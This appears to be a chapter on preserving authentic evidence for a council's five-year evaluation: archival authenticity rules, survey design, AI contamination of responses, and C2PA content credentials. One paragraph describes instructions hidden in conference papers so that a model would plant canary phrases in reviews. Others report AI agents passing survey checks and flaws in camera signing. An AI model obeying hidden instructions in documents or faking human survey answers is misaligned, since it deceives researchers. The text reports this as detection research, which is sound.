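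A file can also change while its meaning stays the same. In 2030 the city archive converts the panel file from an old spreadsheet format to a new one. The hash no longer matches, but every question, answer and date is unchanged. The record keeps its integrity under the definition InterPARES adopted, because its intended message is unaltered.

How much a conversion may change depends on the record. An authentic copy of an email can be plain text if it still shows the author, addressee, recipients and date. A map has to keep its colours and the way it presents features. If a clerk had marked doubtful answers red in the panel file, a conversion that dropped the colours would lose essential information even if it kept every number. The archive would be wise to keep the old file and its hash too, so that somebody can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

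### What an archive has to check

Because the archive was not present when the council collected the answers, it has to judge from the council's record-keeping whether the file is likely to be authentic. The InterPARES Authenticity Task Force, chaired by MacNeil, drew up eight **benchmark requirements** for that purpose. The right-hand column applies them to the panel.

| Benchmark requirement | What the archive might look for |
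|---|---|
| A.1 Every record has explicit, inseparable information about its identity and integrity | Author, addressee, dates, subject, related files and attachments; the offices responsible; later notes and technical changes |
| A.2 The creator controls who can create, change, annotate, move or destroy records | Separate staff accounts and a log of every change |
| A.3 Procedures prevent, detect and correct loss or corruption | Regular backups, and a list of changes since the last one |
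| A.4 Procedures protect records against decaying media and changing technology | Planned moves to new storage and formats |
| A.5 The creator has settled the form of record that goes with each procedure | A standard questionnaire and answer file |
| A.6 If the law or the organisation needs authentication, rules settle which records need it, who does it and how | A named officer who signs off each round |
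| A.7 If several copies exist, a procedure identifies the official one | One master file, whatever copies people have in their inboxes |
| A.8 When records leave the live system, a procedure settles which documentation goes with them | A codebook and change log that travel with the answers |

The more of these eight requirements the council met, and the more fully it met them, the stronger the **presumption of authenticity**. The task force set no minimum. Duranti reports that every case-study system that contained records met at least two of the eight.

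Judging a record system by the number of requirements it meets would be a mistake. A council might have excellent backups and a standard questionnaire but let any employee edit the answers. It would score well, but its backups would preserve the edited answers along with everything else.

The case studies give some reason to worry about this. MacNeil reports that organisations relied mostly on general controls over a whole system, such as passwords and user profiles, and cared more about integrity than identity. Many were confident that these controls protected their records, but some had so few controls that their confidence was clearly misplaced. Several pointed to their audit trails, the logs of who did what, but the researchers often could not find out which actions the logs covered.

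Judging a record by the system that stored it is a respectable approach. Canadian evidence law used to favor the original document because alterations are easier to see on it. For electronic documents, it now lets a party prove the integrity of the system that stored them instead.

If the presumption is too weak, the archive has to move on to **verification** and examine the records themselves. It can compare them with backups or copies elsewhere, look for them in a register of letters sent and received, analyse the text and the storage medium, study the audit trail, or ask a trusted third party to testify. Suppose twenty council employees had shared one password to the panel file. The archive could ask the survey company for its copy. If all 800 answers matched, the shared password would matter much less, so long as none of the twenty could also have accessed the company's copy.

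Once the archive has taken the file in, it becomes responsible for keeping it authentic. It does this by making copies, and before it can certify any of them it must meet all three **baseline requirements**:

- **B.1 Controls over transfer, maintenance and reproduction.** The archive keeps unbroken custody, applies and monitors security procedures, and ensures that copying does not change the content or any required annotations and elements of form.
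- **B.2 Documentation of copying.** The archive notes the date and the person responsible, how the copy relates to what the creator handed over, and how the copying affected the record's form, content, accessibility and use. If the archive knows that a copy does not fully reproduce the elements that show identity and integrity, it tells users so.
- **B.3 Archival description.** The catalogue explains the context of the records and the changes they have gone through since their creation.

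The stricter rule seems fair, because an archive cannot repair the council's record-keeping from 2027 but can control its own. A certified copy need not look like the original, since InterPARES allows an archive to certify even a "simple copy", which reproduces only the content. The certificate stands until somebody proves it wrong.

### Why an archive can keep only the ability to reproduce a record

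This emphasis on copies follows from the conclusion of the project's Preservation Task Force, which MacNeil quotes, that nobody can preserve an electronic record, only the ability to reproduce it. A disk holds bits, and software has to turn them back into a readable document every time somebody opens the file.

In a plain text version of the panel file, the answer 4 is the eight bits 00110100. Software has to recognise them as the character 4 and put it in the right column. The reader then needs the codebook, which explains what the numbers mean. If the codebook has gone missing by 2032 and the evaluator guesses that 1 was the favourable end of the scale, they will count a supporter who answered 4 as an opponent, even though every bit is intact and the hash still matches.

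Archivists had accepted unbroken custody as sufficient proof that a paper record was authentic. But an archive could hold the panel file without a break for five years and still present it wrongly. The project therefore expanded the chain of custody into a **chain of preservation**, which InterPARES defines as a system of controls over the record's entire life cycle. It covers every action that affects how a system stores the record or presents it to a reader. Controls inside a single system are not enough, because they can fail when somebody takes the record out or modifies the system. Unbroken custody is still a baseline requirement, but the archive must also be able to show what happened to the record during that time.

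The chain starts with the council. If nobody saves the codebook in 2027, the archive may have no way to reconstruct it.

The task force had built a model of an ideal electronic record, based on diplomatics, and hoped to work out which elements each type of record needed to be authentic. MacNeil acknowledges that the task force gave up on this typology after four rounds of case studies, because it found no general link between authenticity and the presence of particular elements. Authenticity depended far more on procedures and local circumstances.

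A surprising number of the systems did not appear to contain records, because their contents kept changing. Duranti mentions university student databases and several government registers, and concludes that most large databases in electronic administration could not support accountability. A website that displayed the panel's current average and overwrote it every month would have the same problem. The council would need to save a fixed copy after each round, or at least keep a full history of the changes.

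### Objections to the archival test

Under the usual definition, in the international standard ISO 15489, a record is authentic if people can prove that it is what it purports to be. That claim only determines what the archive has to test. If a letter purports to come from the transport department, the evidence for or against it comes from the register and the minutes. Duncan complains that the definition is close to circular, since a record cannot be authentic just because somebody claims that it is, but the standard does require proof.

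The InterPARES framework itself contains a circularity that is harder to resolve. The task force recognised that nearly all electronic records change in some way after their creation, and it considered the changed records authentic because their creator relies on them in its regular business. But a council could rely on a corrupted file for years without noticing. The task force replied that reliance alone is no longer enough for electronic records, so it set benchmark requirements for supporting evidence.

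Duncan also doubts whether a copy can be authentic, and points out that if authenticity comes in degrees, nobody can say where full authenticity begins. Archivists have a decent answer to both objections. A certified copy is presented only as a faithful copy. The degrees in the InterPARES scheme describe how strongly an archive can presume that a record is authentic, so an archive can be 70% or 99% sure that it has the council's real file without implying that the file is only partly real. Someone still has to judge which features of the file are essential, and reasonable archivists could disagree about the red cells.

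Relying on the keeper's honesty is a harder problem. A copy counts as authentic because the official keeper attests to it, and the same keeper writes the documentation that supports the attestation. MacNeil says a keeper must earn the position of "trusted custodian" by showing that it has no reason to alter the records or let others alter them, and that it can avoid or at least minimise loss and change. The council would fail the first test because it has a stake in how the closure looks in 2032, so it should give the panel file to an archive it doesn't control.

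MacNeil adds that custodians owe users an honest account of their decisions and compromises, and that the scheme aims to establish probability rather than certainty. This is reasonable, but a custodian could alter the holdings and still write a convincing account of how they were kept, so detecting the alteration requires evidence outside the custodian's control.

An archive could meet all these requirements and still leave most people out. Diplomatics developed through the study of papers from rulers and courts, and Duranti limits it to documents from practical, administrative activity. She warns that it may reveal little about an amateur photograph or a mother's message. Even when official records include people with little power, officials may control how those people are represented. After emancipation in the Danish West Indies in 1848, formerly enslaved people on St Croix testified to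 a court in English, and the clerk wrote down their words in Danish. The depositions, which run to more than 1,500 pages, could be authentic and still give us the witnesses' words only through a colonial clerk's translation.

Archivists disagree about whether they should choose which records to keep. Jenkinson thought that choosing would spoil the records' impartiality, so he wanted the selection finished before records reached the archive. Eastwood reports that archivists have almost universally condemned this view, but he has some sympathy with the worry behind it, since people who decide what to save also help to decide what the archive is. Community archives, by contrast, deliberately collect what official bodies did not. A narrower reply is that authenticity was never a test of coverage. By checking authenticity, the evaluator can learn whether the panel's 800 answers are the ones that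 residents gave, but not what the council would have heard from everyone it didn't ask.

### Recording what an AI tool did

The early InterPARES work assumed that people made the decisions about a record and that software stored and displayed the results. Archives now use AI to process their holdings, for instance to find notaries' marks on old parchments. InterPARES Trust AI (2021–2026), the project's fifth phase, studies the benefits and risks of such tools and how archival principles should shape them. Duranti's lecture *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (2025) reports that the project has 101 partner organisations in 42 countries.

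The project's most useful idea for an evaluator is **paradata**, information about the procedures and tools used to create or process a record, how the tools operated, and who used them. Paradata helps a reader work out how a record came to be as it is, while metadata is for finding, displaying and analysing the record.

Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh's *Positioning paradata* (2023) traces the term "paradata" to the survey researcher Mick Couper, who saw in the late 1990s that computerised questionnaires could capture people's keystrokes, cursor movements and scrolling as well as their answers. Specialists in digital heritage later used the term for the decisions behind a computer reconstruction of, for example, a ruined building. One of them, Mark Mudge, called the split between metadata and paradata "a distinction without a difference" and preferred the term "provenance". He may be right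 about the word, since paradata fits easily within archivists' understanding of provenance, but he agreed that people should document the process.

Suppose the 2027 panel also invited written comments, and the council used an AI model to sort them by theme. The model put 20% of the comments under "problems with deliveries". In 2032 a newer model puts 35% of that year's comments there. Either residents have become more worried about deliveries or the new model applies that label more broadly. If the archive kept the original comments, the evaluator can run the 2032 model on them. If that model puts 33% of the 2027 comments under deliveries, only 2 points of the 15-point increase come from a change in what residents wrote.

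The evaluator can do this without any paradata, but only after noticing that the model had changed. A table of percentages would not show that change, or whether anybody had corrected the model's mistakes by hand in 2027. For that, the archive needs what Duranti calls technical paradata, such as the model's version, training data, settings, test results and logs. It also needs organisational paradata, such as the council's AI policy, its staff training and its assessment of the likely effects. Where people and an AI system share decisions, the logs should show when control passed from one to the other and why.

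Research on explainable AI concentrates on how a tool got from an input to an output. An evaluator also has to know who chose the tool, what they used it for and who could overrule it. An explanation of why a model filed a particular comment under "deliveries" would not provide that information.

The law does not yet give much help in deciding what to keep. *Navigating accountability* (Cameron, Franks and colleagues, 2025) studied AI laws, regulations and frameworks from the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Singapore. It found that they clearly describe activities that would require records, but that it can be hard to tell which documents would be sufficient evidence. RIMPA (2025), drawing on the InterPARES work, advises archivists to gather paradata throughout an AI system's life.

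It may also be unclear who is responsible for this. Duranti describes a study of Carleton University's "digital twin", a virtual model of the campus kept up to date with sensor data. The researchers found many connected systems, several layers of contractors, records that kept changing and no governance structure for the whole. Each operator had authority over only its own system, and the study left open who was accountable for preserving the records. The city could easily face the same problem if a survey company ran the sorting model, a cloud provider hosted it and the council received only the percentages. The model might no longer exist by 2032, so the council would need contracts in place before the 2027 round began that required the handover of comments, settings and logs.

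## Collecting human judgments for later comparison

The council can run its first panel round only once. If it forgets to ask a question in January 2027, or throws away some of the answers, the evaluator in 2032 will not be able to recover the missing information. Most of the work of making a baseline therefore comes before the panel answers any questions.

### Setting up the panel

Suppose the panel has 1,000 adult residents, a little more than the 800 answers assumed earlier. Half are heavy users, who consult an AI assistant every day, and half never use one. In January 2027 they all answer the question "Are you for or against closing the main shopping street to cars, all day and all year?" on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). The words "all day and all year" matter because someone who would welcome a Sunday closure might oppose a permanent one.

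A good baseline question still makes sense five years later. If the council closes the street in 2029, a question about whether to close it will become one about whether to reopen it. The council should add a question that would still make sense after the closure, such as how much of the city centre cars should be able to use. It should also ask how many collisions residents think happen on the street each year, since the evaluator can check those answers against the log.

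The council finds its panel by drawing addresses at random and writing to them. Posting a link would be cheaper but would risk attracting bogus responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers promoted on social media in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, considers polls that recruit offline by random sampling "generally immune" to bogus respondents, though such polls have other problems.

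The letter includes a short form about daily habits, including AI use, and the council invites people until it has 500 heavy users and 500 non-users. This leaves out everyone who uses an assistant occasionally, so the panel's average is not the city's average. The council should therefore keep the screening results, which show how common each group is. If 30% of adults are heavy users and 20% are non-users, the panel represents half the city's adults, and heavy users should count for 60% of any average for that half. The two groups will also differ in age, work and car ownership, so the council needs to record those too.

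With 500 people in a group, chance can easily move a percentage by about 4 points in either direction. If a third of them have moved away or lost interest by 2032, the margin grows to about 5 points.

An interviewer asks the questions face to face, so that residents can't have a chatbot answer for them. The opinion questions come before the resident sees anything an AI system wrote, including any summary of the arguments that the council might want to test. This order has a measurable effect. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether news stories were true with the help of an AI verdict. The verdict influenced people about as much as six other people's judgments when they saw it before forming an impression, but only about as much as three and a half when they had recorded their own impression first.

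Detailed questions about AI come last, because asking about chatbots earlier might make people wonder what the council wants. Non-users need to be asked these questions too, because someone who has never opened an assistant may still read AI-written summaries above their search results without counting that as using AI.

### What to store

One resident's stored answer might look like this:

| Field | Stored value |
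|---|---|
| Resident code and group | R-0417, heavy user |
| Recruitment | Address drawn at random; letter sent 9 November 2026; accepted after one reminder |
| Date and method | 14 January 2027, 18:20; in person; interviewer 12 |
| Questionnaire | Version 3, English, with the full wording and order of every question |
| Order of options shown | From "strongly against" to "strongly for" |
| Answer | 4 |
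| Reason, word for word | "The buses get stuck behind people looking for a parking space" |
| AI use in general | One assistant, several times a day, mostly for work |
| AI use on this subject | Asked it about the closure once, in December |
| AI use in answering | None |
| AI output shown before the answer | None |
| Quality flags | None |
| Later corrections | None |

These fields include the order of options because, as Mercer explains, inattentive people in online surveys tend to pick answers near the top of the list. If the 2032 questionnaire reversed the list, the answers could change even if opinions had not. The names and addresses belong in a separate file, since privacy law may require the council to delete them. The council should hash the finished answer file before anybody starts analysing it.

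The resident's reason is worth keeping because two people can answer 4 for unrelated reasons, and one person's score can stay the same while their thinking changes. If R-0417 still answers 4 in 2032 but now talks about air quality in phrases that a popular assistant often produces, the evaluator has something to investigate. Written reasons also help catch people who are not giving their own judgment. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared passages by human writers and AI. The researchers ran every written reason through an AI-text detector and excluded participants who had used AI to write theirs.

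A British case shows why raw survey answers are worth keeping. In April 2025 the Bible Society published *The Quiet Revival*, based on YouGov polling. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, the report claimed that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. After outsiders questioned the result, YouGov rechecked its 2024 data with new tools and found fraudulent responses, and the Bible Society withdrew the report. NatCen's *No revival in sight* finds attendance still below its pre-pandemic level. Pew Research Center notes that in the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

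Nobody has shown that AI produced the false answers. If true attendance had stayed at 8% and half of the fraudulent respondents claimed to go to church, fraud in only about one response in ten would have been enough to raise the survey's figure to 12%. An evaluator comparing judgments from 2027 and 2032 could likewise mistake a rise in false answers for a change of opinion. If YouGov had kept only the totals, it could not have gone back to check the individual responses for fraud.

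The council should mark doubtful answers and leave them in the file. *A dataset on radical and extremist attitudes in Europe* marks and keeps the answers of 154 people who responded suspiciously fast and 912 who took more than three times as long as the typical person, so later users can decide whether to include them.

### Keeping samples of what AI systems told people

The stored answer records that R-0417 asked an assistant about the closure in December. It doesn't record what the assistant replied, and the resident may not remember. The evaluator can't ask the same assistant again in 2032, because the company will probably have replaced the model several times, perhaps without changing the product's name.

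The council therefore needs its own samples. It could write 20 questions that a resident might ask, such as "Will closing the street hurt the shops?", and put them every month to the three assistants that panel members use most. Because answers vary between attempts, it should ask each assistant every question 20 times, which gives 1,200 answers a month. It should save each complete answer with the exact question, the product, the model version if the company discloses it, the date, the language, and whether the assistant could search the web.

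Suppose the share of answers that mention lost trade jumps from 30% to 80% in February 2028, just after one company changes its model, and heavy users begin to mention lost trade in the next panel round. The evaluator would have a good lead but not proof, because residents might have read a local newspaper's campaign about struggling shops that month, and the assistants might have found it through web search.

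The samples also come from a test account, and a real resident might get a very different answer by asking "Why is the closure such a stupid idea?" or by using an assistant that remembers they own a shop. Some panel members may agree to share their own conversations about the street, which would be better evidence of what they saw. Those who agree are unlikely to be typical, so the council should collect both these conversations and the test samples. Even with a complete log, the council would know only that someone received the text, which they may have ignored.

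### How AI gets into surveys and ratings

**Contamination** is the presence of AI-produced or AI-influenced material in a record presented as independent human judgment. Whether an answer is contaminated depends partly on how it is labeled. If an assistant talked R-0417 into supporting the closure, the 4 is still a good record of what the resident thought in January 2027. It becomes contamination if the council files it as an opinion formed without AI.

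*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI can affect survey responses. Participants may get partial help, for example by asking a chatbot to translate a question or polish an answer. They may delegate the whole survey to an AI agent that operates the browser. They may also behave differently because AI is around, even if they don't use it, for instance by avoiding phrases that sound like a chatbot. The face-to-face interview prevents full delegation and most partial help, but it can't prevent this change in behaviour.

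People who do small online tasks for money often get partial help from language models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated, from keystrokes and a text classifier, that 33–46% had used a language model (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Summarising is unusually tempting to hand over, so the figure doesn't carry over to a five-point opinion question. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking them not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, which is a serious defect in data meant to show how people differ.

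Researchers do not always notice when online workers submit answers written by AI. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed them. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the researchers' survey itself.

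Expert raters who have promised not to use AI sometimes do it anyway. The machine-learning conference ICML let its 2026 reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed limited help. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper, visible only to a model, to include in the review two phrases picked at random from a list of 170,000. They caught 506 reviewers who had accepted the ban breaking it in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. This is a minimum, because the method catches only reviewers who give the paper to a model and paste in the result.

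Fully automated respondents are a newer worry. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of the quality checks in 6,000 trials. Small, freely available models can also pass attention checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran agents based on three such models through a test survey 600 times, and all three passed the checks built into its pages every time.

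These experiments show that an agent can get through, but not how many do. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on a range of AI agents, then dropped the tests that agents usually passed or people often failed. Of the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five remaining tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Removing the suspect responses lowered Mechanical Turk respondents' average ethical rating of AI use in surveys from 2.33 to 1.22, closer to the in-person group's average of about 0.86.

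Some of the respondents who failed were probably human. They may have looked up answers or pasted text. There was plenty of bad data before AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman that traced many apparent bots to people in other countries who fill in surveys for money. In the November 2024 online poll that Mercer analysed, 10% of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, while only 1% of written answers looked like AI output.

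The low figure for Prolific fits the company's own study, which found little infiltration by chatbots. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Westwood declined to work on that study and objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders test its authenticity checker. The result from Zhang and colleagues deserves more weight because their study had no such problem.

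Zhang and colleagues' most capable agent, whose designer knew all the tests, passed every test it attempted. They take some comfort from its cost, which was $6.23 per survey when the participant's fee was $1. That is reassuring about people who want to earn money, but much less so about a city consultation, where a shopkeepers' group or a cycling campaign might want to change the result and could add a hundred invented residents for $623.

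### Why the council cannot just filter the answers later

If the council did use an online form, better detectors may not be able to remove the AI-assisted answers by 2032. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) took real answers from three surveys and had AI models rewrite them, invent new ones, or imitate a particular respondent throughout a whole survey. Existing detectors were fairly good at spotting invented answers but did little better than chance on the imitations.

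Their own method considers all of a person's answers together. The imitators answered more of the optional questions than people did, kept their answers to similar lengths and rarely wrote just a word or two. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people, the method caught 27.7% of the imitations, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detector.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 online answers came from such agents. The method would flag about 14 of them, along with about 48 real residents. Deleting the flagged answers would remove more than three residents for every agent and leave 36 agents in the data. Mercer found that filtering respondents by matching them to voter records slightly increased the error in the poll, mainly because it removed genuine people who had declined to give their names and addresses.

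Zhang and colleagues did far better than this, partly because they could observe how respondents typed. Typing patterns alone flagged none of the in-person group and 37% of Mechanical Turk respondents. A typing pattern can't be reconstructed from the finished text, so a council that collects answers online has to record it as people type. The council should also ask each person for several written answers. When Wang and colleagues removed half of the written questions, their method lost most of its advantage.

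### When many people agree because of one AI answer

A set of human judgments can be contaminated even when every answer is sincere, if many of the answers depend on the same AI output. This problem is subtler than false answers mixed in with true ones.

Lu and colleagues model this with people who judge, one after another, whether a news story is true. Each person has a private impression and sees both a label from an AI system and the earlier people's decisions. Suppose private impressions are right 70% of the time and the label is right 85% of the time. An impression then shifts the odds by a factor of 70/30, or 2.33, and the label shifts them by 85/15, or 5.67.

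The label marks the story as false. The first person privately thinks it is true, but the label's odds of 5.67 outweigh her impression's 2.33, so she judges it false. She would have done the same if she had privately thought it was false, so the next person learns nothing about her impression from her judgment. Everyone after her is in the same position. When ten people have judged the story false, an observer who treats their judgments as independent will raise 2.33 to the tenth power and get odds of about 4,800 to 1 that it is false. The correct odds are 5.67 to 1, however many people have judged it.

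If the label is less accurate than a person's own impression, early judgments reveal what people privately think. Once enough of those judgments agree, everyone else follows them. The crowd can still end up agreeing with a wrong label. If impressions are right 70% of the time and the label is right 60% of the time, this happens in 38% of the cases where the label is wrong.

Real people follow the AI less closely than this. Lu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people, in which the AI was right 75% of the time and people's own impressions only about 51.5%. Perfectly rational participants who knew those figures would all have copied the AI. On average, the actual participants gave the AI verdict about half the weight of their own impression, although about 20% of them fell into a group that gave it at least equal weight. So the extreme case describes a minority,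 at least in this one experiment with 40 news stories.

The council's panel members don't see one another's answers, so they can't imitate each other, but they can still share a source. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about the people whose preferences AI companies use in training. If these raters work under the same conditions, their judgments may be correlated, which would make the effective sample smaller than the number of raters. By a standard formula, *n* people whose errors have a pairwise correlation of *r* carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With 500 heavy users and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 19 people.

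How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Suppose 400 of the 500 heavy users believe that the closure will ruin the shops. If the council wants to know how many heavy users believe this, the answer is 80%, wherever they got the idea. But if the council treats their belief as evidence that the shops are in danger, it may be counting one chatbot's answer 400 times. To find out whether it is, the council asks people for their opinions before they consult the assistant and keeps samples of the assistant's output.

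### Collections from before ChatGPT

By January 2027, the panel's heavy users may have been consulting AI assistants for years. Their answers are a baseline for later changes, but they can't show what the same people would have thought if they had never used AI. Researchers might look for evidence of that in material from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

Many records of human writing and opinion from before chatbots became common are still available. Wikipedia's complete database copies from 2022 can still be obtained, and its edit histories show when each sentence appeared. Survey archives hold decades of answers. Robyn Speer's data set wordfreq records how often people use words in dozens of languages, based on text up to about 2021. Speer stopped updating it in 2024 because generated text had polluted the web. An evaluator who suspects that residents have picked up words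 that a chatbot uses often could use wordfreq to check how common those words used to be. Old material also helps to train and test detectors of generated text. Wang and colleagues used surveys from before 2020 to be sure that people had written the original answers.

If an evaluator can prove that a judgment was collected before ChatGPT's release, neither ChatGPT nor any later model could have written it, though an earlier one could have. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* describes a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults that included articles written by GPT-3. Generated text was rare then, so an ordinary survey answer from that time was very likely written by a person. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* applies this reasoning carefully. Its researchers are fairly confident that people wrote the answers in two studies from early 2022, when few people used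 language models, but say they can't give the same guarantee for a third study from late that year.

Judgments written by people may not be honest or independent either. Pew was already investigating false answers in 2020, in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*. Lu and colleagues cite field experiments in which earlier ratings pushed later ones up or down, so an old page of five-star reviews may contain fewer independent opinions than reviews. Some older text wasn't written by people at all. Long before ChatGPT, a simple program wrote most of the articles in the Wikipedia for the Philippine language Cebuano, which has more articles than any other edition except the English one.

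Many people are missing from these collections. Wikipedia is written by people with the time and inclination to edit an encyclopedia, so an article about traffic policy does not measure what residents think. The word counts in wordfreq don't show who held which opinion. An 18-year-old who joins the panel in January 2027 was about 13 in 2022, too young for any adult survey from that time. Nobody in 2022 was answering the council's question about this street.

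The phrase "before AI" is also misleading. For years before 2022, social networks and video sites used machine learning to choose what people saw, and search engines used it to rank results. If a recommendation system had shown residents angry videos about cycle lanes during 2021, a survey that year would already reflect its influence. An evaluator who compared that survey with the 2027 panel could measure only changes since then, whatever their cause. It would be more accurate to label the old survey "before ChatGPT" and to note which feeds and search engines people were using.

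The council can still get some use out of its old surveys. Suppose it finds one from 2019 that asked, "Should there be fewer cars in the city centre?" The answers are not comparable with the panel's, because the question is broader. But the council could ask the 2019 question again in January 2027, word for word, after the new question. This would add about ten seconds to each interview and give the evaluator one rough comparison that starts before ChatGPT.

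## Attaching proof of origin to photographs, video and documents

The panel's answers are evidence of what residents thought about the shopping street in 2027. To find out what the street looked like, the evaluator will probably use photographs and video, which are now easy to fake convincingly. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals, publishes a standard for recording where such files came from. Under that standard, software attaches signed provenance data, called **Content Credentials**, to a media file.

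### From the camera to the newspaper

Suppose that on 14 May 2027 a photographer for the local newspaper takes a picture of the street jammed with cars. Her camera supports the C2PA standard, so it holds a secret signing key and a matching certificate. Canon (2026) announced such a system for news organisations, with two camera models and a service that issues certificates and timestamps. The company planned to start in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026.

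When she presses the shutter, the camera writes several **assertions**, which are statements about the picture. The standard has 20 ready-made types, and every credential must include two of them (C2PA, 2025). One records actions, in this case that the camera created the picture. The other is a **hard binding**, which usually contains a hash of the picture. The camera then lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a **claim** and signs the claim with its secret key.

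If somebody later paints a bus out of the picture, the picture's hash no longer matches the hard binding. The forger can write the new hash into the hard binding, but then that assertion no longer matches the claim. If the forger corrects the claim as well, the camera's signature fails, and only the camera's key can make a new one. The forger could delete the whole credential and sign the picture with a different key, but the new credential would name a different signer.

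Honest editing changes the hash too. When the newspaper's picture editor crops and brightens the photograph, software that supports the standard writes a new credential and carries the earlier version along as an **ingredient**:

| Part of the credential | After capture | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Created | Cropped, brightened |
| Hard binding | Hash of the original picture | Hash of the edited picture |
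| Ingredients | None | The original picture, with the camera's credential |
| Signature made with | The camera's key | The newspaper's key |

A picture can have other kinds of ingredients, such as a photograph in a collage or the prompt someone gave an AI image generator.

When the editing software adds the original as an ingredient, it checks the original and records the result. In 2032 the evaluator may have to rely on that result, because nobody can recompute the hash of a whole picture from a cropped copy. The newspaper should therefore keep the original file, even if the published credential looks complete.

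After publication, a reader can save the picture and upload it to a **validator**, a tool that reads credentials. The validator checks the signature and the certificate, recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the hard binding.

### Who gets onto the trust list

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a credential "valid" if it is intact and matches the file, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also comes from an authority on C2PA's **trust list**. Browsers use a similar list for websites. A campaigner who makes their own signing key could give a forged photograph a valid credential but not a trusted one. The evaluator should look for a trusted credential and then find out who the signer is.

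C2PA also runs a conformance programme for the cameras, software and services that make or check credentials. The programme opened on 4 June 2025. By 14 May 2026 it had approved 54 products from 31 companies, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA describes approval as an independent sign that a product implements the standard correctly. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) object in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that approval depends largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines how the product works or reads its source code. C2PA does ask for evidence, but the applicants supply it themselves, which is a weak basis for calling the result independent.

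### What a valid credential proves

If every check passes, a trusted credential proves that someone with a particular key signed certain statements about the file, and that its protected parts have not changed since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true, as C2PA itself says. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) also warns that legitimate signers can sign misleading statements. For an archivist, a credential is good evidence of provenance and integrity, but reliability still depends on the signer.

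Suppose people who oppose allowing cars on the street ask 30 friends to drive there at the same time, and then photograph the jam. The picture passes every check because the camera took it at that place and time and nobody has edited it. The newspaper could sign it in good faith. To discover that the jam was staged, the evaluator would need other evidence, such as the council's traffic counts for that day or testimony from one of the drivers.

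A forger could also make a picture of a traffic jam with AI, display it on a large, sharp screen and photograph the screen. The camera's record that it captured the picture would be literally true, but most readers would take it to mean that the jam happened. A skilled forger may not need the screen. The engineer Goedecke reports that Neal Krawetz, one of the researchers behind the security analysis, argues that a camera development kit makes it easy to feed a camera a false image.

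In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane as if it were a photograph. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he converted the picture to Nikon's own file format and inserted it into a file from a second camera. He then used a flaw in the signing camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign an exact copy of the picture.

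Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, declaring them invalid before their expiry date. But the available validators did not check for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting, so they kept accepting the picture of the pug. With the check switched on, they rejected it. Nikon also told its customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures as proof of provenance, which hurt honest photographers. If the newspaper's photographer had used that camera, the archive would have needed other evidence for her photograph.

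A stolen key would have much the same effect as the Nikon case, in which no key was stolen. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical attacker who removes the credential and watermark from an AI-generated picture, then uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph. A validator can detect this only if the certificate's owner has noticed and reported the theft and the validator's information is up to date.

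Their study also covers the opposite trick of making a genuine photograph look fake, which could be more useful to a politician who wants to dismiss evidence. Suppose somebody who dislikes the photograph of the jam uses an AI editing tool to erase one piece of litter. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. If a website reduces this record to a label reading "AI", readers will think that the jam was fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing a small copy of the original and marking the edited area, so that readers can see how little changed.

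### Why a missing credential means very little

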